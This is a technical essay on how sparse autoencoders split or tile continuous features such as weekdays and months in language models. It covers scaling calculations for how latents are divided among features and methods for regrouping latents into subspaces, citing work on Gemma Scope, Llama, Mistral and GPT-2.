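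To distinguish tiling from splitting by context, an experiment could vary one quantity in fine steps while keeping the context fixed. Under tiling, each latent should respond to a limited range of values, the ranges should follow one another in order, and a value between two peaks should activate both latents. Under splitting by context, changing the value should leave mostly the same latents active, while rewriting the sentence around it should change which ones are active. The month experiment varied both the month and the text around it, so its 77 latents probably include some of each kind.

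Splitting and tiling can also occur together. If a dictionary has one set of month latents for publication dates and another for weather reports, each set could divide the ring in its own way. The number of latents would then be the number of contexts times the number of tiles per context, so counting every latent as a separate tile would make the tiling seem much finer than it is.

### Do decoder directions crowd together?

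If SAEs tile features very finely, many latents should have a neighbour that points in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues looked for such pairs in Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. For each latent in layer 12 of the 2B model, they measured the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the closest other one. These similarities were much higher than they would be for random directions, but few latents had an almost parallel neighbour.

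In some of the SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. Michaud and colleagues examined these latents in one SAE with about 262,000 latents. Each one's nearest neighbour was dead, meaning that it never activated in a sample of more than 250 million tokens, so it could not help to tile a feature. Many of the live latents responded to single digits or single letters, which is unusual. Michaud and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they wonder whether the SAE began to tile a feature and the penalty on active latents then killed one member of each pair when the two came too close.

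These results are evidence against very fine tiling in Gemma Scope, but not against coarser tiling. We can calculate that evenly spaced directions on a circle have neighbours with a cosine of 0.97 or more only when there are at least 26 of them. The cosine is 0.62 for seven directions, 0.87 for twelve and 0.90 for fourteen. In the earlier calculation with a penalty on each active latent, fourteen directions were enough for complete shattering. A sphere in three dimensions has room for roughly 240 directions before neighbours reach a cosine of 0.97. An SAE could therefore divide a feature among dozens of latents without any two being nearly parallel.

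This also removes much of the apparent conflict with the Llama results. Latents with broad, overlapping responses don't need to be almost parallel. For example, if ten latents are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring directions are 36 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.81.

By contrast, when Michaud and colleagues trained an L1 autoencoder with 7,680 latents on InceptionV1's mixed3b layer, a meaningful fraction of the latents had a very high cosine similarity to their nearest neighbour. These pairs could be neighbouring tiles of a continuous feature such as curve orientation, but they could also be duplicates. Duplicates do not raise an L1 penalty, but they do raise a penalty on the number of active latents, like the one in Gemma Scope. The difference in near-parallel pairs between the two networks may therefore come from the penalties rather than the features. Comparing the images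 that activate each latent in a pair would help tell duplicates from tiles, since duplicates should respond to the same images and neighbouring tiles to slightly different angles.

Dalili and Mahdavi looked for looser crowding among the decoder directions of the Mistral-7B autoencoder. They linked any two latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 and treated each connected set of more than three latents as a cluster. They then divided the number of latents in each cluster by the number of PCA directions needed to explain 80 per cent of the variance among them. The median ratio was 1.67. It was 2.18 for a published GPT-2 autoencoder, with a different clustering method.

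A ratio above 1 can occur without redundancy. Five directions at equal angles have no shared low-dimensional structure, yet four PCA directions are needed to explain at least 80 per cent of their variance (after subtracting the mean), which gives a ratio of 1.25. If 24 latents tiled a circle evenly, the ratio would be 12. The typical cluster in either autoencoder is thus only moderately redundant. However, a few heavily tiled features could still take up a large share of the dictionary without much effect on the median.

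## How many latents does a continuous feature use up, and do rarer features lose out?

A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, so a latent used for an already spanned feature cannot represent anything else. How much this matters depends on how many latents a continuous feature takes and how much the autoencoder would gain by using them for rarer features it has missed. Figures below without a named source are hand calculations.

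### Counting latents on known shapes

A ReLU basis for a d-dimensional feature has 2d latents, one for each half-axis. In the experiment with 256 artificial features in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, TopK autoencoders stayed close to that number as long as k was large enough. On a circle, Dalili and Mahdavi's 90 per cent counting rule gives 4 latents for a half-axis basis and 22 for 24 evenly spaced tiles. Other rules can give very different counts. For the months in Mistral-7B, the total was 77 under one rule and 12 under another.

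The cost of a fine tiling depends on the shape. If one latent is active at a time, the number needed to keep every point within a given error is:

| Largest error allowed | Circle | Sphere in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of r | 16 | about 120 |
| 10% of r | 32 | about 480 |
| 5% of r | 63 | about 1,900 |

Halving the error doubles the number of latents needed for the circle and quadruples it for the sphere. Dalili and Mahdavi gave their autoencoders 256 latents for each of these shapes. With one latent active at a time, 256 latents can reduce the worst error to about 1 per cent of r on the circle, but only to about 14 per cent on the sphere.

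These experiments cannot show whether rare features lose out. The 256 artificial features all occurred equally often and had the same average squared length, so neither frequency nor size favored one feature over another.

### Dividing the latents among features

Michaud and colleagues studied this competition with a model that they adapted from Ari Brill's *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* (2024), which describes how neural networks divide their capacity among parts of a task. Suppose that feature i is present in a fraction pᵢ of inputs, and that the loss when it is present depends only on nᵢ, the number of latents assigned to it. The average loss is then

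p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + … ,

and the autoencoder has to choose n₁, n₂ and so on, which add up to the dictionary size N.

The simplest case has only discrete features, each with one direction and one strength. A feature contributes a loss of 1 without a latent and λ with one, and a second latent doesn't reduce the loss further. With N latents, the loss is lowest when each of the N most common features gets one, so a dictionary ten times as large finds ten times as many features. This fits an earlier finding, cited by Michaud and colleagues, that SAEs learn concepts roughly in order of how often they occur.

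They assume that the loss for a continuous feature keeps falling as n^(−β), where n is the number of latents it uses, and that the frequency pᵢ of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1+α)). Features become rare quickly when α is large, and a feature can use up many latents while its loss falls only slowly when β is small.

At the best division, moving a latent from one feature to another cannot lower the loss, so the last latent must be worth the same everywhere. For feature i it is worth about β pᵢ nᵢ^(−(1+β)). Setting this equal for all features gives

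nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−γ), where γ = (1+α)/(1+β).

Let D be the number of features found. The rarest of them has one latent, so feature i has (D/i)^γ latents, and the total is

N = D^γ (1 + 2^(−γ) + 3^(−γ) + … + D^(−γ)).

If β is smaller than α, then γ is greater than 1 and the sum in brackets approaches a constant. N therefore grows as D^γ, which means that

D ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

The exponent is below 1, so the number of features found per latent shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. If β exceeds α, the sum keeps growing, and D settles at a fixed fraction of N, (β − α)/(1 + β).

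The total loss falls as a power of N in both cases, with the smaller of α and β as the exponent. A smooth scaling curve therefore doesn't show whether a larger dictionary is finding new features or dividing old ones more finely.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent for D is 0.7:

| Latents in the dictionary | Features found | Latents on the most common feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7,500 | 350,000 |
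| 10 million | 38,000 | 3.4 million |
| 100 million | 190,000 | 34 million |

A sparse autoencoder with ten times as many latents learns about five times as many features, and about a third of all latents go to a single feature. The value β = 0.05 is roughly what Michaud and colleagues measured on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions. At this value, halving the loss takes about a million times as many latents.

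### One continuous feature is enough

The formula assumes that every feature is continuous and has the same loss curve. Michaud and colleagues also ran a simulation in which only the most common feature had the loss curve n^(−β), the others were discrete, and α was 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The other 97 million latents went to the most common feature.

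We can check this figure by comparing the last latent on the continuous feature with the last discrete feature found:

β n^(−(1+β)) = D^(−(1+α)), with n + D = 100 million.

For β = 0.05, the solution is D = 2.9 million, so the simulation probably used a value close to that. The exponent relating D to N is the same as before. A single feature with a slowly falling loss can therefore have the same effect on scaling as a population of them.

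The features that this autoencoder misses are all very rare. Under the assumed frequencies, the features beyond the 3 million most common make up only about 0.04 per cent of feature occurrences, however many features there are. The autoencoder can therefore miss a very large number of features while barely increasing its average loss. That is a serious failure for a researcher who wants a list of what the network represents, because rare features matter as much as common ones in such a list.

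### A loss that levels off

A loss of n^(−β) approaches zero as the number of latents n grows, but a loss with an L1 penalty does not. On the circle of radius 1 with λ = 0.1, the average loss is at least 0.095 however many latents there are, because even a latent that points straight at the input incurs a penalty when it activates.

This minimum does not affect how the latents are divided, because it remains however they are divided. The division depends on how fast the part above the minimum falls. On the circle, this part is about 0.28/n², so β is 2 rather than 0.05, and extra latents soon bring little improvement.

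A one-dimensional feature that has strength 1 when present has a loss of 0.5 if the autoencoder misses it. Its first latent lowers that loss to 0.095, a reduction of 0.405. The table shows how much rarer than the circle this feature has to be before a latent reduces the loss more on the circle.

| Latents added to the circle | Average saving per added latent | The other feature loses out if it is rarer by a factor of more than |
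|---|---|---|
| First to fourth | 0.096 | 4 |
| Fifth to eighth | 0.0045 | 90 |
| Ninth to 24th | 0.00026 | 1,600 |
| 25th to 48th | 0.000015 | 26,000 |

Features in language models may well differ in frequency by factors like these, so a common circle can still receive dozens of latents. Suppose α is 0.5, the dictionary has 32,768 latents and all the other features are one-dimensional. A circle gets about 200 latents if it is the most common feature, 20 if it ranks 100th and six if it ranks 1,000th. If the dictionary had 100 million latents, a circle that was the most common feature would get about 11,000, compared with 97 million in the simulation.

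The same reasoning applies to other shapes. If position on a feature has m degrees of freedom, the part of the loss above the minimum eventually falls as n^(−2/m). This gives β = 2 for any curve, including one that winds through many dimensions, and β = 1 for the surface of a sphere in three dimensions. With α = 0.5, β falls below α only when m exceeds four. Age, temperature and calendar year each have one degree of freedom, so tiling them should use far fewer latents than the simulation suggests.

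The concern remains for the spheres on which Michaud and colleagues measured 0.05, because these have at least five degrees of freedom. But their figure understates β, because they measured the slope of the whole loss, including the part that no latent can remove. In eight dimensions, with their settings, that part is 0.0975, and a basis of 16 latents brings the total loss down to 0.21. A slope of 0.05 means that the total loss falls by 21 per cent between 100 and 10,000 latents. If the loss at 100 latents was no higher than that of the basis, the removable part fell with an exponent of at least 0.10. With an exponent of 0.10, ten times as many latents would find 5.4 times as many features, only slightly more than the 5.0 times expected with 0.05.

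The simulation also extrapolates the slow decline in loss far beyond the measurements. Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to about 10,000 latents on the spheres, and nobody knows whether the loss would keep falling at the same rate up to 97 million.

These calculations assume that the encoder can use the extra directions. When the radius varied, the loss levelled off at about 2d latents, which Michaud and colleagues consider the strongest argument against the harmful regime. Each feature would then use a fixed number of latents. A dictionary would find perhaps a quarter as many circles as it has latents, but one ten times larger would still find ten times as many features. They are less sure about features that have few degrees of freedom but ripple through many dimensions, which they did not test.

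### How quickly do features become rare?

The other exponent, α, is even harder to measure, because nobody has a list of a network's true features. Michaud and colleagues tried two indirect methods.

To estimate α, they sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope autoencoders by how often each was active. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, the frequencies fell with a log-log slope of −0.74 in an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one with about 32,000. Assuming that each latent corresponds to one feature, they took these slopes to mean that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model, frequency falls with rank i as i^(−(1+α)), so the slope should be −(1+α), and the measured slopes would give an α of −0.26 and −0.43.

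This changes the conclusion, because a negative α is smaller than any positive β. On this reading, the autoencoders would be in the harmless regime whatever the shape of their features. But the slope must become steeper somewhere beyond the measured range. If frequencies kept falling this slowly, the average number of features per token would grow without limit as the list of features got longer.

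Tiling would also distort the measurement. If a feature is present in one token in 100 and 50 latents divide it evenly, with one active at a time, each latent is active in only one token in 5,000. Common features would then appear as many rarer latents, and the top of the sorted curve would be flatter than the true distribution. A shallow slope could therefore mean that features become rare slowly, or that the autoencoder has already tiled the common ones.

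The second method estimates α from language model scaling laws, which describe how a model's own loss falls as it gets more parameters. If larger models improve by learning additional features in order of frequency, the exponent of this law should equal α. Published exponents are 0.07 and 0.34. Michaud and colleagues call this approach highly speculative, since it assumes that the units a model learns during training are the same features an SAE should find.

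The estimates lead to quite different predictions. The table shows how many times more features a dictionary finds with ten times as many latents.

| α | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0.34 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| 0.7 | 4.1 | 4.4 |

At α = 0.07, even a feature that uses up latents as readily as an eight-dimensional sphere does little harm. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in the harmful regime, because they don't know how often real features occur or what their geometry is.

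### Features that are not separate

The model adds up the losses of different features as if each had its own autoencoder. For this to be exact, each latent must be active only when its own feature is present, its direction must lie in that feature's subspace, and the subspaces of different features must be orthogonal. The total squared reconstruction error is then the sum of the squared errors for each feature, and the L1 penalty is also a sum over features.

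The last condition cannot hold for a large dictionary. A space with 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, far fewer than the 3 million features found in the simulation. In a real network, a latent for one feature therefore also picks up a little of others. Adding a tile to a common feature may cause errors on inputs where that feature is absent, which would make tiling less beneficial than the model predicts. But a new latent for a rare feature may cause similar errors, so it is unclear which addition is affected more.

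A trained latent can also represent more than one feature. In feature absorption, a latent that normally represents a general property stays inactive on some inputs because a more specific latent represents the property there. For example, a latent for words that begin with S might be inactive on "snake" because the latent for "snake" also encodes the first letter. The more specific latent then counts toward two features, so the counts of latents per feature no longer add up to N.

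The model fits TopK autoencoders even less well, because its derivation needs a penalty that adds up over latents, such as L1 or a count of active latents. Under TopK, the features in an input share k active latents, so the loss on one feature depends on which others are present.

The model also assumes that training finds the best division. The dead latents in Gemma Scope, which represented neither a tile nor a rare feature, are some reason to doubt that.

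### Seeing every latent in the data

Tiling may also make training take longer, because a finely tiled feature may need more examples, and a language model has to process text to produce each activation vector. For Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi report that producing the vectors for a million tokens takes about 25 times as long as training their own autoencoder on them, so most of the extra time would go to running the language model.

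They consider N fixed directions for one feature, with one active latent per input, and assign each example to the direction whose line is nearest. A direction that receives no examples cannot be learned from the data. For every direction to receive at least one example with probability 1 − δ, the number of examples must be at least

(N − 1) ln(N(1 − δ)/δ).

This is a version of the coupon collector's problem, in which someone who buys cards at random has to buy far more than the number of different cards, because the last few missing ones take so long to turn up. Since activations may be negative here, 32 lines can cover a circle to within 5 per cent of r. It takes at least 199 examples to see all 32 with 95 per cent probability. A sphere in three dimensions needs nearly 1,000 lines and at least 9,500 examples.

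For comparison, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that one can estimate the whole subspace to within ε from

128 d² ln(2M/δ) (r/ε)²

examples, where M is the length of the activation vector. This grows only with the square of d, whereas N grows exponentially with d. For small d, however, the formulas point the other way. With M = 4,096 and the same accuracy, the second one asks for 2.5 million examples of a circle, and it gives the smaller number only from about six dimensions upwards.

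The reason is that the first formula gives a lower bound on the number needed, while the second gives an upper bound that is far from tight. In the proof's noise-free setting, any two points on a circle that are not opposite each other already determine its plane. The plane is easier to learn than 32 directions in it, but the two bounds do not show this for a circle.

These numbers matter most for rare features. Dalili and Mahdavi trained their own autoencoder for Mistral-7B on 500 million tokens, in which a feature that occurs once in a million tokens would appear about 500 times. That is enough to give each of the 32 lines on a circle an example, though one example is hardly enough to learn a direction well. It is far too few for the 1,000 lines on a sphere, so an autoencoder could at most tile the sphere of such a rare feature coarsely, even if the loss favoured a finer division.

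## Does merging the latents afterwards give the subspace back?

Pooling latents after training can't free the ones that tiling has used up, so it doesn't help with the rare features that a dictionary has missed. It might still fix another drawback of tiling, which is that no single latent describes the whole feature. That requires recovering the list of latents that belong to the feature, the feature's subspace, and each input's position in that subspace (such as the angle on a circle). Given the list, the subspace is easy to recover and the position is somewhat harder. The main difficulty is finding the list, because a flat dictionary doesn't contain it.

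### Merging a known group

In this example, again worked by hand, eight latents point outwards from the centre of a circle of radius 1, at intervals of 45 degrees. Any two of these directions span the plane unless they are opposite.

In a trained autoencoder, the directions may lean slightly out of the plane, and estimating the plane from a closely spaced pair magnifies the error. If two directions lean out by 5.7 degrees on opposite sides, the plane through them is tilted by 8 degrees when they are 90 degrees apart, 15 degrees when they are 45 degrees apart, and 37 degrees when they are 15 degrees apart. A plane fitted to all eight directions, each leaning by the same amount to a random side, is typically off by only about 4 degrees. Estimating the subspace from the whole group is therefore better than estimating it from a pair of neighbours.

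To find the position, we multiply each latent's activation by its direction and add up the results:

m = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f₈v₈.

For a point at 30 degrees, the exact code with the lowest sparsity penalty has an activation of 0.37 on the latent at 0 degrees and 0.71 on the latent at 45 degrees. Adding the two latents' directions, weighted by these activations, gives (0.87, 0.5), the original point. Grouping the components of a complete ICA basis works the same way and loses nothing, but the sum from a sparse autoencoder is only as accurate as its reconstruction.

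Shrinkage from an L1 penalty does little harm. With λ = 0.1 and half the squared error in the loss, the optimal activations for the same point are 0.31 and 0.65. The sum lies at 30.9 degrees, 0.89 from the centre. Over the whole circle, the angle is off by at most 2.4 degrees and the distance stays between 0.89 and 0.90, so adding 0.1 to the distance corrects most of the error.

A tight limit on the number of active latents does more damage. If only one latent can be active, the sum always lies on one of eight lines, and the angle can be wrong by up to 22.5 degrees. Pooling the directions still gives the exact plane, but the position within it is rounded to the nearest line. If we know the radius is 1, we can work out from the size of the activation how far the point is from the latent's direction, but not on which side.

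An incomplete list of latents can also be enough to recover the subspace but not the position of every point in it. If we have found only the latents at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, their directions still span the plane. Their activations reconstruct points between 0 and 90 degrees exactly, but are all zero from 135 to 315 degrees. In the remaining arcs, from 90 to 135 and from 315 to 360 degrees, they reconstruct each point only partially.

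Latents that also respond to other features cause the opposite problem. If the point is at 0 degrees and an unrelated feature adds 0.5 to the activation of the latent at 45 degrees, the sum moves to 15 degrees and its length grows to 1.4. When the circle is absent, the unrelated feature can still activate that latent, which gives a false reading of 45 degrees.

Merging can also remove information. If one latent responds to June in publication dates and another to June in weather reports, and both have similar directions, their sum shows the month but not the context. A researcher may need that context to find the cause of a particular output, but may want to ignore it when studying how the network represents the calendar.

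### Reading weekdays and colours from three latents

We can avoid several of these problems by projecting the original activation vector onto the space that the latents' directions span, instead of adding up the latents' activations. On the circle, this returns every point exactly, whether or not any latent in the group is active, so it removes shrinkage and rounding. It also works when several latents are missing from the list.

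The drawback is that the projection includes anything else that lies partly in the plane. If another feature of length 1 has a cosine of 0.2 with a direction in the plane, it moves the projected point by 0.2, which can change the angle by up to 11.5 degrees. A good encoder would keep the group's latents inactive for the other feature, so the sum of activations would not include it.

Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of reading a feature from a small group. For weekdays and for colours in Llama-3.1-8B, they took the three latents that best accounted for the concept and plotted four views:

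| View | What it uses |
|---|---|
| PCA of the activation vectors | the original vectors, as the reference |
| Projection onto the span of the three directions | the original vectors and the directions |
| Partial reconstruction | the three activations and the directions |
| Activations as coordinates | the three activations only |

The projection came closest to the reference. We would expect this if each concept involves many more than three latents. On the eight-latent circle, three neighbouring latents are all zero for half of the points, so the partial reconstruction and the plot of activations both map that half to the origin, while the projection keeps it.

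This result is stronger evidence about the decoder directions than about the codes, because the successful view uses the original vectors. The prompts also made the task easier because they varied mainly in the concept under study, so few other features could interfere, whereas ordinary text would contain many. The four views do not include a projection onto three random directions, which would be a useful control. Projecting a circle onto almost any three directions gives an ellipse with its points in the right order, but in 4,096 dimensions the ellipse would be only about 3 per cent of the original size, and other variation could easily hide it.

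Engels and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a recovered plane can be useful. They found a group of weekday latents in Mistral 7B whose reconstructions formed a circle in a plane, then moved the model's layer 8 vector around that circle. They measured the effect as the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the intended new one, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. The average was −2.01 with the plane from the latents and −2.58 with a plane fitted directly to activation vectors from the same task.

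The plane from the latents also transferred better to other layers. At layer 6, the layer 8 plane from the latents had an effect of −2.32, while the directly fitted layer 8 plane had almost none, at 0.029. Pooling had therefore recovered a subspace that the model uses, even though the autoencoder had no built-in groups.

### How much position is there to recover?

A recovered plane contains a continuous range of angles, but the network may use only a few of them. Gupta and colleagues measured how strongly small changes to the layer 2 vector in Llama-3.1-8B affected layer 28. The effect was smallest around the seven days of the week and larger between them. When they moved the vector around the circle at a constant speed, the model's output changed little near each day and rapidly between days.

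They also examined about 33,000 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday. The vectors formed seven clusters, with few vectors between them. Different contexts shifted all seven clusters together but did not rotate them around the circle. Rounding the angle to seven values may therefore lose almost no information for weekdays.

The time of day lies mostly outside the weekday plane. With prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", Gupta and colleagues found that moving the weekday vector along the circle hardly changed the predicted hour. Moving it off the circle, in the direction that separates late from early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. Merging the weekday latents would therefore recover the day but not the hour, even though both belong to the same moment.

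Merging the weekday latents adds information about their order. The Apollo Research essay *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that even a perfect list of latents, with a description of when each is active, leaves out important information about where their directions lie relative to one another. On this view, the interesting finding about weekdays is that their directions are in calendar order, rather than that they are similar or share a subspace.

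Engels and colleagues found more structure of this kind in their reconstructions from groups in Mistral 7B, where "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" lies between December and January. These are separate words with their own meanings, so their positions do not show that every point on the circle is meaningful. But the positions do show relationships that would be hard to see from a list of latents and their descriptions.

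### Which latents are active together?

If we do not know which latents belong to a feature, we have to infer it from their directions, the inputs on which they are active, or both. Suppose the circle is present in 1 per cent of tokens, or 10,000 in a million. Two ICA components that span its plane are both non-zero on nearly all of those 10,000 tokens. If each were non-zero just as often but independently of the other, both would be non-zero on only about 100.

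The eight tiling latents are harder to group. With exact codes, each is active on a quarter of the circle, and therefore on 0.25 per cent of tokens. Each pair of neighbours is active together on an eighth of the circle, but latents further apart are never active together.

| Pair of latents | Cosine between directions | Tokens in a million with both active | Expected by chance | Correlation of being active |
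|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° apart | 0.71 | 1,250 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 90° apart | 0 | 0 | 6 | −0.0025 |
| 135° apart | −0.71 | 0 | 6 | −0.0025 |
| 180° apart | −1 | 0 | 6 | −0.0025 |
| Unrelated, equally frequent | about 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Neighbours stand out because they are active together 200 times more often than chance predicts. Opposite latents differ from unrelated ones only in being active together about six fewer times than expected. This barely changes the correlation, because both latents are inactive on almost every token.

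Suppose every latent is active on 0.25 per cent of tokens. Two independent latents would then be active together about six times in a million tokens, with a probability of only about 0.2 per cent that they never are. For a single pair, a complete absence of coincidences would therefore be fairly good evidence that the two latents are related. But a dictionary of 32,768 latents contains 537 million pairs, so even if all the latents were independent, about a million pairs would have no coincidences. Reducing the expected number of such false matches to below one would take about 3.2 million tokens.

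The amount of text required grows with the square of a feature's rarity. A circle present in 0.1 per cent of tokens would need 320 million tokens, and one present in 0.01 per cent would need 32 billion. Neighbouring latents are still easy to detect at these frequencies because they activate together far more often than chance predicts.

Even if we are confident that two latents are never active together, they may not belong to the same feature. A latent for Python code and one for French poetry may never be active together because their subjects do not appear in the same text. To tell whether two latents belong to the same feature, we need additional evidence, such as a chain of overlapping latents that connects them.

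Such a chain exists on the eight-latent circle. If we link each latent to the neighbours it is sometimes active with, all eight end up in one group, and we don't need to detect any exclusions. In pure shattering, only one latent is active at each point, so there is no chain, and the tiling that looks tidiest when we plot its latents can be the hardest to reassemble from activity alone.

Prompts that always contain the feature make it much easier to detect that latents exclude each other. If every prompt mentions a point on the circle, two independent latents that are each active on a quarter of the prompts would both be active on about six out of 100. That is as many expected coincidences as in a million ordinary tokens. But writing those prompts requires already knowing which feature to look for.

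### Grouping latents by direction

Engels and colleagues grouped latents by their decoder directions instead of their activity, reasoning that if an autoencoder covers a plane with many directions, some of them will be close together. They linked latents whose directions had high cosine similarity, treated each connected set as a group, and computed the reconstruction from each group alone. They then looked for circles and other irreducible shapes in the results.

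They first tried this on artificial data with two circles in perpendicular planes, with one circle present in each input. An autoencoder with 64 latents learned directions that lay almost exactly in one plane or the other. Clustering separated the two sets correctly, and the reconstructions from each set closely matched the original circles.

In GPT-2, they divided about 25,000 latents into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly half of them by hand. They also ranked the groups by how hard their shapes were to split into simpler features. The weekday group came 9th, the year group 15th and the month group 28th. For Mistral 7B, they linked each of the 65,536 latents to its two nearest neighbours and removed links with a cosine below 0.5. They inspected around 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 resulting groups and found the weekdays and months again, but no other clear examples.

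The weekday group appeared at intermediate thresholds. A low threshold put nearly all latents in Mistral 7B into a single group, and a high one left each latent on its own. Engels and colleagues do not know why they found so few shapes. Features with such shapes may be rare, they may have more than two dimensions and so be hard to recognise in a plot, or the clustering may have missed them.

On the circle, a cosine threshold of 0.5 links neighbouring latents if more than six are evenly spaced, so the method would find the eight-latent tiling. It would miss the four latents along the half-axes, because neighbours there have a cosine of 0 and opposite latents have a cosine of −1. Grouping by direction works best when a feature is finely tiled and can fail when a few latents span it.

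Engels and colleagues suggest combining cosine similarity with the Jaccard index, which is the number of inputs on which both latents are active divided by the number on which at least one is. On the circle, this index is one third for neighbouring latents in both the eight-latent tiling and the half-axis solution. A suitable threshold would therefore link the half-axis latents that cosine similarity does not link.

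### Pooling local codes with the help of time

An earlier paper, *The Sparse Manifold Transform* (Chen, Paiton and Olshausen, 2018), used the order of the data to find which directions are neighbours. Chen and colleagues applied sparse coding to short video clips, and the dictionary elements were striped Gabor patches. They treated these elements as landmarks that tile a continuous surface of positions, orientations and sizes.

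Two neighbouring landmarks can look different pixel by pixel. For example, if we shift a striped patch sideways by a quarter of the stripe spacing, its cosine similarity with the original is close to zero. In a video, however, a moving edge activates one landmark and then the next, so the order of the frames shows that the two are neighbours.

The method first computes a sparse code αₜ for each frame t and then multiplies it by a pooling matrix P. It chooses P to make the pooled code move in as straight a line as possible, so that each frame lies halfway between the one before and the one after:

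Pαₜ ≈ ½Pαₜ₋₁ + ½Pαₜ₊₁.

A further condition keeps the pooled coordinates uncorrelated and fixes their variance, since otherwise a matrix of zeros would satisfy the equation. If a point moves around the eight-latent circle at constant speed, the smoothest pooling weights, apart from those that give a nearly constant coordinate, are the cosines and sines of the latents' angles. These weights are the decoder directions, so the method gives the same sum of activations times directions as before.

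Chen and colleagues encoded video patches of 20 by 20 pixels with 4,000 dictionary elements, then pooled each code down to 200 numbers. The sparse codes varied erratically from frame to frame, but the pooled codes changed smoothly. To test whether pooling had grouped related elements, they found the nine nearest neighbours of each of 500 elements, in both the pooled space and pixel space. The neighbours in the pooled space were more alike in length and orientation.

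Pooling also kept most of the information. They estimated the original sparse code from the 200 numbers by finding a sparse, non-negative code with the same pooled values, and this gave a good approximation of the video. In a simpler example with 300 landmarks on a disc, two pooled numbers were enough to recover a single point, and 21 were enough to recover four points at once with small shifts in their positions.

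*Minimalistic Unsupervised Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform* (2022) applied the idea to points on two intertwined spirals in a plane. Each point activated only one dictionary element, as in pure shattering, but pooling still produced coordinates that varied smoothly over the dictionary. Recovering the subspace would not help here, because both spirals span the same plane. The method needs information about which elements are neighbours to separate the spirals and locate a point along one of them.

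Text has no equally convenient order, because the weekday or temperature in a document does not usually change gradually from one token to the next. A researcher could write prompts in order of temperature, but would need to know in advance that temperature is the feature of interest.

### The Ising model

Bhalla and colleagues used only the pattern of which latents are active together. They fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose atoms point up or down and influence one another. In their version, sᵢ is 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not, and the probability of a whole pattern s is

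p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over all pairs of latents and the second over single latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if the two latents tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other. A coupling of zero means that the two are independent once we know the rest.

The last property is an advantage over simply counting how often latents occur together. If latent A often occurs with B, and B with C, then A and C will also occur together more often than chance predicts. The Ising model can account for this through B, with zero coupling between A and C.

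Computing the probability of every pattern is impossible for a large dictionary, so Bhalla and colleagues used an approximation that predicts each latent from all the others. According to the model, the logarithm of the odds that latent i is active is

2(hᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsⱼ),

with the sum over the other latents j. They chose the couplings that made these predictions fit best, with regularisation to limit overfitting. They then divided the latents into groups with strong couplings inside each group, ignoring the signs so that exclusion also counts as a connection. Finally, they checked whether a few PCA directions accounted for most of the variation in each group's activations.

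The rarity of latents affects this method too. For two latents on their own, the coupling is a quarter of the log odds ratio. This gives 1.67 for neighbours on the eight-latent circle, but only −0.46 for opposite latents that fire together once in a million tokens, perhaps because of noise. If they never fire together, the estimate goes to minus infinity without regularisation, so the size of a regularised estimate depends largely on how strong the regularisation is.

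#### Recovery on artificial shapes

On the benchmark with 48 artificial shapes, the couplings formed blocks that matched the true shapes, most clearly at intermediate k. Reconstructions from the recovered groups reproduced the geometry of all eight shape types.

This test was easier than one on a language model would be. In samples with four of the 48 shapes, each shape is present about 8 per cent of the time. If eight latents tiled a circle at that frequency, opposite latents would fire together by chance about 430 times in a million samples, compared with six times for a circle present in 1 per cent of tokens. An absence of such coincidences would therefore be much easier to detect.

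Bhalla and colleagues also chose the shapes in each sample at random, so no two shapes tended to occur together. But in text, weekdays often appear near clock times, and temperatures near seasons. The Ising model can remove indirect associations that other latents account for, but a direct association could still come from either one continuous feature or two features that often appear together.

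#### Three known concepts and a new one

For Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues compared five similarity measures on the leading three latents for each of three concepts, colours, weekdays and temperature. A good measure should give high values within each concept's set and low values between sets. The Ising couplings and the conditional co-activation probability (how often one latent is active when another is) separated the concepts most clearly. Cosine similarity between decoder directions and the correlation of activations did not recover the three sets. They also tested pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two latents are active together with how often they would be by chance.

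The test was small, with only nine latents and nine pairs that belong together. It does not show that the Ising model is worth its extra complexity, because the much simpler conditional probability did about as well. Conditional probability is almost as insensitive as correlation to exclusion between rare latents, so its success also suggests that latents for the same concept often overlapped. This fits the description of these autoencoders as diluted rather than shattered.

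The test may also have been biased against cosine similarity. If Bhalla and colleagues selected the three latents with the same rule as for their capture score, the rule favoured latents with dissimilar directions. On the eight-latent circle, it would select the latent at 0 degrees and then one at 90 or 270 degrees, which have a cosine of zero with each other. Engels and colleagues' method could still connect these two through the latents between them, but a test with only the leading three leaves those out.

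Bhalla and colleagues then applied the Ising method to a BatchTopK autoencoder with 32,768 latents, without specifying which concepts to look for. They found separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias. The method can also suggest new candidates, since it found a group they had not been looking for, which represents uncertainty in scientific writing, such as the degree of measurement error or imprecision. Testing whether the model uses this feature as a continuous quantity would require changing it directly and observing the output, as they did for temperature.

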